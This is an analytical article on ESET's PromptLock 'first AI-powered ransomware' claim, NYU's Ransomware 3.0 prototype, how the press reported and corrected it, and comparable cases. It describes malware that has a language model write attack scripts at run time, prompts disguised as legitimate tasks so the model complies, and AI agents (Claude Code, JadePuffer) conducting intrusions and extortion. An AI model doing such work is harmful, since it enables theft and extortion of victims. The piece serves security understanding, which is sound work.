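# PromptLock and the "first AI-powered ransomware" claim: how the press and other researchers responded

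## What ESET announced and what the code turned out to be

In August 2025, the Slovak computer-security company ESET announced what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware and named it PromptLock. The malware was a handful of files that an ESET researcher had found on a public scanning website. Engineers at New York University (NYU) had written the code for an academic study and called it Ransomware 3.0.

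Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Its programmers normally write all the harmful code in advance. During an attack, PromptLock gets much of that code from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text, including program code, in response to written instructions called prompts. ESET called PromptLock "AI-powered" because of this run-time generation.

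Security researchers call code a proof of concept when someone wrote it to show that a technique is possible, and they describe malware as "in the wild" when someone has used it against real victims. Both kinds appear on VirusTotal, a website where users upload suspicious files for many antivirus engines to scan and where researchers look for new malware. A file's presence there is little evidence of who wrote it or whether it has ever harmed anyone.

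### The announcement and its dates

Anton Cherepanov, who found the files, is a principal malware researcher at ESET and has extensively researched Sandworm, a Russia-aligned group known for destructive cyberattacks, according to his LABScon conference biography, *Anton Cherepanov*. He also led ESET's investigations into Industroyer, the malware behind a 2016 blackout in Kyiv, and NotPetya, which disrupted businesses worldwide in 2017.

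ESET told The Hacker News (2025) that someone in the United States uploaded the samples to VirusTotal on 25 August 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU's Work* (2025), Cherepanov found them on the morning of 26 August and ESET went public later that day. It posted a thread on X, which Infosecurity Magazine (2025) quoted, and an article on its research blog, where ESET (2025) listed seven samples, four for Linux and three for Windows. Cherepanov had analysed them with a colleague, Peter Strýček. ESET issued a press release on 27 August. According to NYU's *Cybersecurity News and Insights*, the university announced a study on 28 August in which language models carried out complete ransomware attacks on their own. On 3 September ESET added a note to its blog post saying that academic researchers had contacted it and that the prototype from their study closely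 resembled PromptLock.

Accounts differ on how quickly NYU came forward. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, a notice from the university's engineering school, says ESET learned the truth two days after its announcement. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) places the contact in the following week. NYU publicised the study on 28 August, two days after the thread on X, so the shorter figure may refer to that publicity rather than to any message to ESET. ESET's note gives no date for the contact. The documents show only that the study was public by 28 August and that ESET acknowledged the connection on 3 September, eight days after its first announcement.

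### How the program works

PromptLock consists of a main program that stays the same and scripts that change. The main program, written in the language Go, contains fixed prompts that it sends to gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI had released earlier that month. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its files and run it without using OpenAI's servers. The prompts reach it through Ollama, software that runs such models and takes requests from other programs. The model returns short scripts in the language Lua, which the main program executes on the victim's machine. These scripts list the files, inspect them, copy some out and encrypt them.

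Models often write code that does not work, so PromptLock has a routine for correcting it. According to ESET's threat report for the second half of 2025 (ESET, 2025), the program sends the record of each script's execution back to the model for evaluation. If the script failed, the main program tells the model to correct it and runs the new version. Because a model's output varies even when the prompt is the same, each infection can produce different scripts.

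PromptLock's model does not have to run on the victim's computer, although ESET's first descriptions of it running "locally" suggest that it does. The model's files take up several gigabytes, and ESET told The Hacker News that an attacker could keep them on a separate server and connect the victim's network to it. Without a connection to that server, an infected machine would have the prompts but no model to turn them into code.

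PromptLock showed signs of being experimental. ESET had not seen it in any attack, and its function for destroying files did not appear to work yet. The prompts included a Bitcoin address linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, so a victim who paid would have sent the money to Nakamoto rather than the attacker. ESET later cited the address as one of its reasons for judging PromptLock a proof of concept.

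### How dangerous ESET thought it was

ESET's description of PromptLock varied between its texts. In its press release of 27 August, ESET (2025) called PromptLock "a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate". The company acknowledged that the program was a proof of concept, but added in the same sentence that "the threat it represents is very real". In the same release, Cherepanov said that AI had eliminated the need for teams of skilled developers and that "a well-configured AI model is now enough to create complex, self-adapting malware".

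In an interview on ESET's website, however, he was asked whether this was sophisticated malware or something a novice could write. He said it had some sophistication and novelty, but that "the current implementation does not pose a serious threat". He also thought that good security software could stop it, because the program that requests the scripts stays the same even though the scripts vary from run to run. He told The Register, in remarks excerpted in Briefly's *Here's how ransomware crims are abusing AI tools*, that it could "in theory" be used against organisations but looked for now like a proof of concept.

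His statements are mostly consistent if the strong ones are about what a better-built successor might do and the cautious ones are about the files he had. The remark about a well-configured model is harder to defend. It is in the present tense, and PromptLock is poor evidence for it, because the six researchers who turned out to be behind it had to write the main program, the prompts and the correction routine before the model could contribute anything.

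Cherepanov considered it "almost certain" that criminals would use AI to create new ransomware families. He expected the public to face ransomware that is more sophisticated, spreads faster and is harder to detect, with attacks on individuals, small businesses and critical infrastructure as well as large organisations. He gave no dates or quantities, so his forecasts are hard to evaluate.

### The study behind the code

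In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) studied whether an LLM could run a ransomware attack from start to finish without a human operator, how well it would choose its targets, and what traces the attack would leave on a computer. Md Raz, the lead author, is a doctoral student at NYU's Tandon School of Engineering. His co-author Meet Udeshi told Washington Square News (2025), the NYU student paper, that the team wanted to alert the security community to a new class of threat. He said they started in late July and finished their evaluation by the end of August.

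The prototype works in four phases. In *reconnaissance* it gathers basic facts about the machine and lists the user's files. In *leverage* it picks out the sensitive files and tries to read them. In *launch* it selects and carries out an attack, which can involve stealing, encrypting or destroying files. In *notify* it writes a ransom note that refers to what it found.

Raz and colleagues tried this on a Windows personal computer, a Linux company server and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that stood in for an industrial controller. For each environment, they prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files and planted ten sensitive files in each set, such as tax returns, password lists or access keys. They used two of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. The models ran on a separate machine with two graphics processors, connected to the test computers over a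 local network. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each task succeeded on the personal computer, server and controller, in that order.

| Phase and task | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance: describe the machine | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 90 / 90 |
| Reconnaissance: list the files | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Leverage: pick out sensitive files | 100 / 90 / 100 | 70 / 70 / 70 |
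| Leverage: read their contents | 20 / 10 / 40 | 90 / 100 / 90 |
| Launch: choose the attack | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Launch: carry it out (steal / encrypt / destroy) | 70 / 90 / 100 | 50 / 80 / 90 |
| Notify: write the ransom note | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

Each figure is based on about ten runs, so a gap of ten points amounts to a single run. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored low on reading files mostly because it often refused to write code that would open private files. The team didn't use a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). The attack still went ahead because the later steps could use the list of file names. In one such run, the only effect of the refusal was that the ransom note lacked personal details.

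The success scores for finding sensitive files look too high. The paper defines success on that task as finding all ten planted files, and it reports that the larger model succeeded in every run on the personal computer and the controller. But it also reports that the larger model found an average of 83% of the planted files on the personal computer and 48% on the controller. If every run had found all ten files, both averages would be 100%. The averages seem the safer guide, and across all environments they were 69% for gpt-oss-120b and 63% for gpt-oss-20b. Washington Square News and iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* both gave a range of 63 to 96%, but the 96% in the paper is the share of already selected files that the larger model's attack went on to affect.

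Ransomware's encryption has to work if the victim is to pay for a key, and whether it worked depended heavily on the model. The larger model always implemented the cipher correctly, while the smaller one did so in only one of the eight runs in which its encryption script executed. According to the researchers, an attacker could compensate for most of the errors with a modified decryption tool, but in rare cases the result might be weak encryption or unrecoverable files. They conclude that the task needs the larger model, but the samples Cherepanov analysed referred to the smaller one.

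The evidence about the traces the program leaves is weaker. The scripts did differ every time, even when the prompts were identical. To see what a monitoring system might notice, the researchers recorded a run on the simulated server in which the program encrypted nine of the ten planted files, and they found little unusual processor or disk activity. They infer that this kind of ransomware could escape tools that look for the heavy disk use of older strains. But encrypting nine files is very little work for any program, and the researchers themselves attribute the low activity to the narrow choice of targets.

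A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, the fragments of words in which models process text. Raz and colleagues put the cost at about $0.70 at the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-5, its commercial model, and at close to nothing with an open-weight model. They argue that criminals could therefore profit from attacking victims who were previously too small to bother with. But the $0.70 covers only the model's output. They assume that the attacker is already inside the machine, and they leave out negotiating and collecting a ransom. The prototype also has no way to persist on a machine (after a restart, for instance), spread to other machines on a network or gain higher privileges, and it lacks advanced methods of evading security software. Raz and colleagues list these limits and suggest that others could add the missing parts.

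### How the file reached VirusTotal, and what ESET changed

In CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*, Raz said the team had uploaded the program during final testing and that ESET found it without knowing its academic origin. iTnews reported that the team had not clearly marked the file as research. Raz said none of the major antivirus products detected it at the time. ESET's find and the coverage that followed led the team to announce the project earlier than planned, but Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" because it drew attention to the threat.

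This is slightly at odds with the paper, which states that the team never deployed the prototype outside controlled test environments and released no usable samples. The copies on VirusTotal fit that statement only if they could do no harm on their own, which is the university's position. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* describes a program that will not function outside the laboratory. This is probably because the program depended on the team's server for its model.

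Raz attributed the initial alarm to an "erroneous belief that our prototype was in-the-wild ransomware". ESET had not claimed that, and the first reports by The Hacker News and Infosecurity Magazine, a week before the company's correction, already included its view that PromptLock was probably a proof of concept. But ESET did not know who had written the code, and a press release about how cybercriminals operate made readers more likely to guess wrongly.

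On 3 September ESET added a note identifying who had made PromptLock, leaving the original text in place underneath. ESET wrote that the study supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept, but that "our findings remain valid" and that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. In its threat report of December 2025, ESET went further on the origin, writing that the NYU prototype "matched the analyzed sample", and again called PromptLock the first of its kind. It also reprinted Cherepanov's comment about the well-configured model almost word for word. On the next page Juraj Jánošík, who directs ESET's automated systems, predicted that direct use of AI to generate malware would remain "limited and specific", and that the real change would come in scams and other forms of deception.

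## How the press reported and corrected the claim

ESET said that PromptLock was the first AI-powered ransomware and that it was probably a proof of concept, but the company gave the first claim more prominence. The first post of its six-part thread on X, which Infosecurity Magazine reproduced, contained only that claim. In a separate post, ESET wrote that "multiple indicators" pointed to a proof of concept or a work in progress. This caveat was available from the beginning to anyone who read past the first post, and nearly every reporter included it.

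### The first reports

Headlines in the first week varied more than the articles beneath them. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* presented ESET's claim as fact. So did *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers* (Witts, 2025), on Expert Insights, a site that reviews security products. TechRadar's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted* went on in its headline to say "why we should all be worried". PC Gamer's *Oh goody, the 'first known AI-powered ransomware' has been discovered* put the claim in quotation marks. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock* said in its headline that the first AI-powered ransomware had emerged, but the line below described the ransomware as a proof of concept.

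Other headlines were more careful. The "could be" in ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first 'AI-powered' ransomware* expressed doubt about whether PromptLock was the first, not about whether anyone had used it. CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks* left out "first". Notebookcheck's *ESET uncovers PromptLock ransomware prototype powered by local LLMs* used "prototype", and BleepingComputer used "experimental" for a story that Digitpatrox republished as *Experimental PromptLock ransomware uses AI to encrypt, steal data*. The calmest headline was The Stack's *AI ransomware discovery not a cause for concern... yet*.

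The table shows where each outlet said PromptLock was probably a proof of concept, and whether the outlet got answers from ESET beyond the company's published posts.

| Outlet | Where the caveat appeared | Answers from ESET |
|---|---|---|
| SecurityWeek | Subheading and text | No |
| TechRadar | Second paragraph | No |
| ITPro | Midway through the text | No |
| Tom's Hardware | Nowhere | No |
| PC Gamer | Late in the text | No |
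| Expert Insights (Witts) | Text, after an opening with "in the wild" | No |
| CyberScoop | Text, after an opening with "in the wild" | Yes, from Cherepanov |
| The Stack | Text | Yes, from Cherepanov |
| The Hacker News | Text | Yes, from the company |
| BleepingComputer (Digitpatrox) | Headline ("experimental") and text | Yes, from the company |

Tom's Hardware, unlike the other outlets, left out ESET's caveat that PromptLock appeared to be a concept tool. Its writer quoted ESET's Mastodon post, including the remark that the function for destroying files seemed unfinished, but assumed that PromptLock had users, which nothing in ESET's posts supported. He joked that AI had "convinced at least some ransomware operators to use local models". PC Gamer took the story from Tom's Hardware, but its writer also went back to ESET's original post and restored the caveat. He found it "rather worrying",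 since a concept tool might mean that someone was developing a more sophisticated version.

TechRadar's alarming headline rested on a similar forecast. The article said that nobody had yet seen PromptLock used against victims, but that it was "only a matter of time". John Scott-Railton, a spyware researcher at Citizen Lab, commented in ITPro that ordinary attackers were just starting to use private AI models and that "we are unprepared". He may have been right about attackers in general, but PromptLock turned out not to be evidence of this, because no attacker had made it.

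CyberScoop and Witts both wrote in their opening sentences that ESET had found the ransomware "in the wild", and both contradicted this further down. Witts wrote a few paragraphs later that the attack had "not yet been uncovered in the wild". Perhaps they first used the phrase loosely, for malware found anywhere outside its author's computer, which would include a file on VirusTotal. But a reader who stopped after the opening would have taken it to mean attacks on real victims.

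The interviews produced better evidence for the caveat than the thread did. Cherepanov told CyberScoop that PromptLock had not appeared in ESET's telemetry, the data that its security products send back from customers' computers. This is a direct check on whether the malware was in use, though it doesn't rule out an attack on computers that ESET doesn't cover. He told The Stack that the current version posed no serious threat, and the site based its headline on that judgement. The Stack also reported that ESET had not been in touch with OpenAI or Ollama about the find. BleepingComputer, in the Digitpatrox copy, added a technical clue. PromptLock encrypted files with SPECK, a lightweight cipher that is better suited to the chips in radio tags and is an odd choice for ransomware.

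Some of the reassurance was also mistaken, because the model could run on a server elsewhere instead of on the victim's computer. SecurityWeek argued that an attack would need Ollama running on the victim's own system, which most computers lack the resources for, but acknowledged the remote option in its next paragraph. PC Gamer told readers they could make PromptLock "obsolete" by not running AI models at home. SecurityWeek was on sounder footing in saying that the attack would also depend on a poorly segmented network, or on one that let outgoing traffic reach a language model unchecked.

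ESET's Irish office also dropped the caveat. Its warning, carried in TechBuzz Ireland's *ESET Ireland Warns of First AI-Powered Ransomware Threat*, did not mention a proof of concept. ESET Ireland wanted businesses and public bodies to treat the discovery as a "serious wake-up call", and its spokesman George Foley said that AI "has now joined the cybercriminal's toolkit". ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, kept the caveat when it relayed CyberScoop's report in *PromptLock*.

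### The corrections

Before the press linked PromptLock to NYU, BleepingComputer reported, in the story Digitpatrox copied, that a security researcher had claimed the malware as their own project and said it had somehow leaked. The story doesn't name the researcher or mention a university. If the researcher was on the NYU team, the explanation later changed, since Raz said the team itself had uploaded the file.

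The corrections themselves began on 3 September, when ESET added its note about the NYU study. The Hacker News updated its article the same day to attribute the code to the university and include a statement from Raz. The update presented ESET as now saying that PromptLock was "actually" a proof of concept, although the original article had already reported that assessment. The new information was that ESET knew who wrote the code.

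Security Boulevard reported that the message from NYU had backed up what ESET already believed. SecurityWeek also treated the disclosure as confirmation in "PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real". Other outlets kept some of the earlier alarm in their headlines. On 4 September PCMag Australia ran "PromptLock Ransomware Is Just a Research Project, But It's Still Disturbing", and The Register followed a day later with "The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware".

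Derek B. Johnson, who had already covered the story for CyberScoop, interviewed Raz for a follow-up published on 5 September. He learned that the team was withholding the generated scripts, the requests to the model and the records of the program's behaviour because it feared attackers would use them. The Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and a New York State agency had funded the work. But Johnson repeated that ESET had claimed a discovery "in the wild", and in the next paragraph recalled that ESET had told him at the time that the code looked unfinished or like a proof of concept.

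Other outlets repeated the error without the qualification. Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* referred to an ESET researcher "who'd mistakenly thought the ransomware was 'in the wild'", although Cherepanov had told reporters the opposite. In *PromptLocker*, Lars Becker of the German trade site it-daily wrote that ESET had claimed to find AI-supported ransomware in the wild and that this was a "misunderstanding". iTnews, which NYU had contacted directly, reported that ESET had assessed the files as "functional ransomware developed by malicious actors".

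The iTnews sentence conflates whether the program was finished with who made it. ESET had judged from the start that the program probably wasn't finished, so "functional" is wrong. ESET had no information about who made it, and "proof of concept" doesn't settle that question, because criminals write test versions too. Infosecurity Magazine added a note on 5 September describing an "initial belief it was criminal malware". That reasonably describes the impression ESET's press release gave, although the company had not said that criminals made the program.

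Part of the error probably came from NYU, since The Hacker News and iTnews both printed Raz's statement about an "erroneous belief" without challenging it. The error may also have spread through Tom's Hardware, which had left out the caveat in August. Slashdot quoted a follow-up article from the outlet, and the Ukrainian site ITC.ua cited Tom's Hardware when it wrote that ESET had mistaken the sample for a real threat. ITC.ua and Becker also both call the malware "PromptLocker", a name ESET did not use, so their accounts may well share an origin.

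Becker also introduced a new mistake when he wrote that the researchers had deliberately avoided destructive functions because this was an academic experiment. ITC.ua likewise called the missing function a logical step in a controlled study. But the NYU team's tests included attacks that destroyed files, so academic caution cannot explain the omission.

In the same statement, Raz said the episode showed that such systems were "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts", as quoted by The Hacker News. This overstates the prototype's sophistication. ESET's researchers had correctly judged the program to be experimental. They missed its academic origin, but the file did not state that origin, and leaving out a label does not require sophistication.

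Raz told CyberScoop it was "pretty good" that people had started to discuss the threat and defences against it, and that having the prototype "presented as in the wild really made coverage widespread". That phrase may have helped, but the word "first" seems a likelier cause, since it appeared in most of the first-week headlines described above and "in the wild" appeared in none. ESET kept the "first" part of its claim after NYU came forward.

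A real crime also helped keep the subject in the news. On 27 August the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The Hacker News and Infosecurity Magazine mentioned this case alongside PromptLock in their original articles. In its September article, SecurityWeek cited the case to argue that AI-powered ransomware was real even though PromptLock was only a prototype, and noted that some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. The comparison is loose because a person directed Claude Code during those attacks, whereas the NYU team built its program to run without an operator.

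### How long the original version lasted

Some outlets still published the August version after ESET's note of 3 September. Mexico Business News' *ESET Unveils PromptLock* (2025), from 5 September, opened by calling PromptLock a new ransomware variant that marked a turning point in cybercriminals' methods. The next day, the South African broadcaster eNCA published an interview with ESET spokesman Allan Juma under the title *First ever AI powered ransomware uncovered*. Its written introduction described a "new threat" and did not mention NYU, although ESET had known of the connection by 3 September.

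The omission affected a database of AI incidents run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The database separates "incidents", in which an AI system has led to harm, from "hazards", in which it plausibly could. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) classes PromptLock as a hazard, with an AI-generated explanation that the prototype had not harmed anyone. The page also assesses each listed press article separately, and it labels the eNCA item an incident because the ransomware "directly causes harm through cybercrime". It labels the PCMag, Register and CyberScoop articles, which reported the university's role, as hazards. The overall classification is correct, but a count based on the individual article labels would include an attack that never took place.

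Bloomberg covered the story on 17 September in its cybersecurity newsletter, with NYU's authorship in the headline. The version on Bloomberg Law begins with Cherepanov searching for new threats and finding something "he'd never seen before". NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, publicised its part under almost the same headline and told readers that PromptLock was "not actual malware". That goes further than the corrections in the security press, even though the program did steal and encrypt files in the team's own tests.

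*The Very First AI-Powered Ransomware Is Here* (Madgula, 2025), published by the Indian site Sify on 26 September, contained both the original claim and the correction. Madgula opened with the discovery of the world's first AI-powered ransomware, which she called "a new robot-made horror". Further down, she correctly explained that NYU engineers had built it as a proof of concept. But she introduced this as the most horrifying part of the story, writing that it had "all started out as legitimate research". The wording suggests that the project later became something else, although it was research throughout.

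The longest-lasting error appears in *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)* (Janus, 2026), which the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) published in May 2026, eight months after the correction. Janus describes PromptLock as "recently discovered" and cites it as an example of the more sophisticated malware families that generate harmful code as they run. She doesn't mention NYU or the proof of concept, and she writes that the program downloads an OpenAI model, which ESET had told The Hacker News it does not do. Janus is an experienced researcher who spent more than a decade at antivirus firms and is a principal researcher at HiddenLayer, a company that secures AI systems.

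Her source was ESET's press release of 27 August. ESET added its note about NYU to a separate blog post, so a reader of the release could easily have missed the university's role. But ESET did state in the release that it considered PromptLock a proof of concept, and her account omits that too.

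## Whether PromptLock was the first AI-powered ransomware

NYU's disclosure settled who had written PromptLock, but ESET still called it the first AI-powered ransomware. Whether it was depends largely on what "AI-powered" means. Researchers and reporters used the phrase in three senses, and PromptLock has a good claim to be the first in only one of them.

### Three meanings of "AI-powered"

AI-written malware is code that someone produced with a model's help before the attack, and it needs no model to run. Malware that calls a model, such as PromptLock, sends prompts to one while it is running and acts on the replies. In an AI-operated attack, the malware can be ordinary, but an AI agent (a model connected to tools) does the work of a human attacker. The agent chooses a command, reads the result and decides what to try next.

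*3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's report for the security company Bitdefender, divides AI attacks in a similar way. "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" attacks differ in how much of the malware a model wrote, while in "AI-operated" attacks, AI runs the intrusion. PromptLock does not clearly fit any of these categories, because a model writes its code during the attack.

"AI-powered ransomware" can mean malware that calls a model or an attack operated by AI, and the two are easy to confuse. SecurityWeek used the Claude Code extortion case to argue that AI-powered ransomware was real, without noting that it had switched from the first meaning to the second. Claude Code helped run that attack rather than supplying scripts to a malicious program.

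### ESET's claim in three premises

ESET's claim comes down to three premises:

1. PromptLock is ransomware.
2. A language model powers it.
3. Nothing known earlier was both ransomware and powered by a model.

The doubt about whether PromptLock is ransomware arises because ransomware exists to extract payments, and Raz and colleagues had set up no way to collect them. But the code attacks files and demands money as criminal ransomware does. It also handles keys the same way, locking the key to the victim's files with a second key so that only the attacker can release it. A criminal could easily have put in a different Bitcoin address.

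PromptLock is ransomware only if the word refers to a kind of program rather than a crime. ESET evidently meant a kind of program, since its products detect the samples as "Filecoder", a name that describes what the code does regardless of who wrote it. In its September note, ESET called PromptLock a proof of concept but stood by its findings. Those positions are compatible if a prototype can be ransomware, though ESET didn't argue that it can.

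Whether a model "powers" PromptLock is debatable, because people wrote much of the program in advance. The NYU team fixed the prompts, the tasks and the order of the four phases. The encryption prompt includes an outline of the cipher for the model to turn into a script. If the model's script for stealing files fails, a routine built into the main program uploads them instead. SonicWall, a network-security company, later analysed PromptLock and found separate prompts for the encryption code and the ransom note.

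Still, PromptLock cannot encrypt documents without the model, because its main program contains no code for doing so. That seems enough to call it "AI-powered" in the sense of malware that calls a model.

PromptLock is a weaker example of an AI-operated attack. Raz and colleagues call it "LLM-orchestrated", and nobody has to intervene once it starts. But the model chooses from three predefined attacks (steal, encrypt or destroy) and is never given the whole plan. The researchers worded each request to look like a legitimate task, partly so that the model would comply. They also laid out the steps in advance, which an agent running an intrusion would have to work out itself.

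### What was known before PromptLock

The word "known" limits ESET's claim to cases that had become public. The table lists PromptLock and the main cases people have compared with it, in the order they became public.

| Case | Became public | Meaning of "AI-powered" | Encrypts files | Real victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug | July 2025 | Malware that calls a model | No | Sent to real targets |
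| PromptLock | 26 August 2025 | Malware that calls a model | Yes | None |
| Extortion with Claude Code | 27 August 2025 | AI-operated attack | No | At least 17 organisations |
| Ransomware made with Claude | 27 August 2025 | AI-written malware | Yes | None reported |
| MalTerminal | September 2025 | Malware that calls a model | Can generate code to do so | None found |
| JadePuffer | July 2026 | AI-operated attack | Yes | One production database server |
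| 3AM school attack | November 2026 | Partly AI-operated attack | Yes | A group of UK schools |

LameHug, which some researchers call PromptSteal, was the first malware seen getting its commands from a live model, according to Trend Micro's *The Signs Were There*. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* attributes it to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload*, citing Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reports that attackers emailed it as an attachment disguised as an AI image generator. One sample did generate images, while a separate part of the program queried a model for malicious purposes. People wrote the lure and sent the emails, and Trend Micro classifies the program as a human-operated tool for stealing data.

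LameHug therefore called a model before PromptLock did, and it also reached real targets first. It doesn't refute ESET's claim, because it was not ransomware. BlackMamba, an earlier prototype that Raz and colleagues cite, doesn't refute it either, because it used an AI to write a keylogger (a program that records what the user types) while it ran.

MalTerminal is a more serious candidate for the first AI-powered ransomware. The security company SentinelOne presented it in September 2025, about three weeks after ESET's announcement. According to SC Media's *Novel malware taps GPT4 for ransomware creation*, the program contacts OpenAI's GPT-4 through an interface that dates the malware to before November 2023. The user chooses between "ransomware" and "reverse shell", a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, and GPT-4 then writes the code. Paganini (2025), in *Researchers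 expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, called it the earliest known malware with a model built in.

TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant* reports that SentinelOne found no evidence that anyone had deployed MalTerminal, which may have been a proof of concept or a testing tool. The files found with it also suggest this, since they included FalconShield, a defensive tool that uses GPT to judge whether a program is malicious, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. But ESET can't dismiss MalTerminal because nobody used it, since nobody used PromptLock either. A better objection is that MalTerminal is a tool for making ransomware, not ransomware itself, since a person has to pick "ransomware" from a menu before the tool generates any.

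If MalTerminal counts, "first known" becomes ambiguous, because PromptLock was the first such program to become known but is no longer the earliest one known to exist. Both readings were defensible on 3 September, when ESET wrote that its findings remained valid. By December, when ESET's threat report again called PromptLock the first of its kind, MalTerminal had been public for three months.

Raz and colleagues made a narrower claim, which has held up better. They described their work as the "first threat model and research prototype of LLM-orchestrated ransomware", and said that to their knowledge nobody had demonstrated a complete attack of this kind with targeted payloads and personalised extortion. MalTerminal doesn't contradict that claim, because its user decides what it does.

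Ransomware described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) would also be a candidate for the first AI-powered ransomware if "AI-powered" meant AI-written. A UK-based seller used Claude to develop it and advertised it on criminal forums from January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a kit with a control panel $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have implemented the encryption or the evasion techniques without Claude. The seller's role was to direct the development, package the product and find buyers. Anthropic reported no attacks that used the ransomware.

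If the versions on sale in January already contained code written by Claude, this ransomware is at least seven months older than ESET's discovery of PromptLock. But the finished product runs without a model, and Anthropic didn't disclose Claude's part in it until 27 August, the day after ESET announced its discovery.

### Attacks that an AI agent carried out

The other case, the extortion of at least 17 organisations, was a real crime in which Claude Code did much of the operator's work. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords, disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools and sorted the stolen data. It also studied victims' finances to set ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000, and occasionally more. The criminal gave it a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing, but Anthropic says Claude still made both tactical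 and strategic decisions.

Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", in remarks excerpted by OODA Loop. The attacker threatened to publish the stolen data but did not encrypt anything, which Anthropic contrasted with "traditional ransomware". If theft and extortion alone count as ransomware, this was a real AI-operated case from August 2025, though ESET announced PromptLock a day before Anthropic disclosed it.

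In July 2026 the cloud-security company Sysdig claimed to have found "the first documented case of agentic ransomware", which Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, defined as an extortion operation that a language model drove from end to end. JadePuffer is Sysdig's name for the operator. The agent used a known flaw to enter a server running Langflow, software for building AI applications, and searched that server for passwords and keys. It then attacked a separate production server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note in the database.

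Clark inferred from the way the attack proceeded that a model was in control. The agent sent more than 600 pieces of code, many with comments explaining their purpose, such as one marking "high-ROI" databases for deletion. When it could not log in to an administrator account it had created, it sent a working correction 31 seconds later. It also acted on text that someone had planted on the first server. The planted text and a reference to a file saved "inside the jail" suggest that this server was a decoy for observing attackers. Sysdig's account of the second server is based on commands captured from the first.

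A person still played a considerable part. Clark's report said that the origin of the database password was unknown and that Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions. According to IT Pro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, he later clarified that a human had set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chosen the victim. This contradicts Trend Micro's account that nobody picked the target or arranged the access.

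Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, objected that second-hand reports were losing sight of the human who directed the model. In remarks published in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), he said this person appeared to be unskilled. The agent had printed the encryption key once without saving it, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the data. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's developer documentation. Clark left open whether the model had recalled the address from its training data or the operator controlled the wallet, which had received about 46 bitcoin. Trend Micro concluded that the address was not the attacker's.

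A critic who says that PromptLock was not ransomware because it could not collect a ransom would probably have to exclude JadePuffer for the same reason. JadePuffer, unlike PromptLock, had a victim, and Trend Micro accepts it as the first agentic ransomware but considers the outcome closer to destruction than to working extortion.

Walton's objection concerns how autonomous the attack was. The Claude Code extortion case more directly challenges the claim that JadePuffer was first, because it fits Clark's definition about as well and became public ten months earlier. JadePuffer counts as first only if the definition requires encryption or destruction, as Trend Micro's does. Trend Micro also mentions another autonomous intrusion, about seven weeks before JadePuffer, which reached a real victim but only stole data.

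The 3AM case is different again, because the ransomware itself was conventional and any use of AI came earlier, in the intrusion. 3AM is a criminal service that supplies ransomware to other attackers, and researchers first saw its encryption program in February 2023 (Coker, 2026, *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compro*). Between 10 and 19 September 2026, one of its customers broke into the network of a group of UK schools, copied 40 finance-related files and encrypted 37 machines.

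Baciu bases his case for AI involvement mainly on timing. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. Moving to a new task took minutes. He thinks a person chose each step and a model handled the retries. The attacker also called the schools' backup software with a connection setting and login method that didn't match its manual, which is the kind of mistake a model makes when it generates a call without access to the manual.

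The evidence is indirect, and Baciu acknowledges its limits. Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's machine, so it doesn't know which model was used or whether a person was copying commands and results by hand. Baciu calls it the first case of this kind "we have investigated", which allows for earlier cases elsewhere. Woollacott (2026) dropped that qualification in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, calling it the "first case of this kind".

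### The version of ESET's claim that survives

PromptLock was the first publicly known program that worked as ransomware and relied on a language model to write its harmful code as it ran. No case made public by 26 August 2025 contradicts that, and the claim holds even though academics wrote the program.

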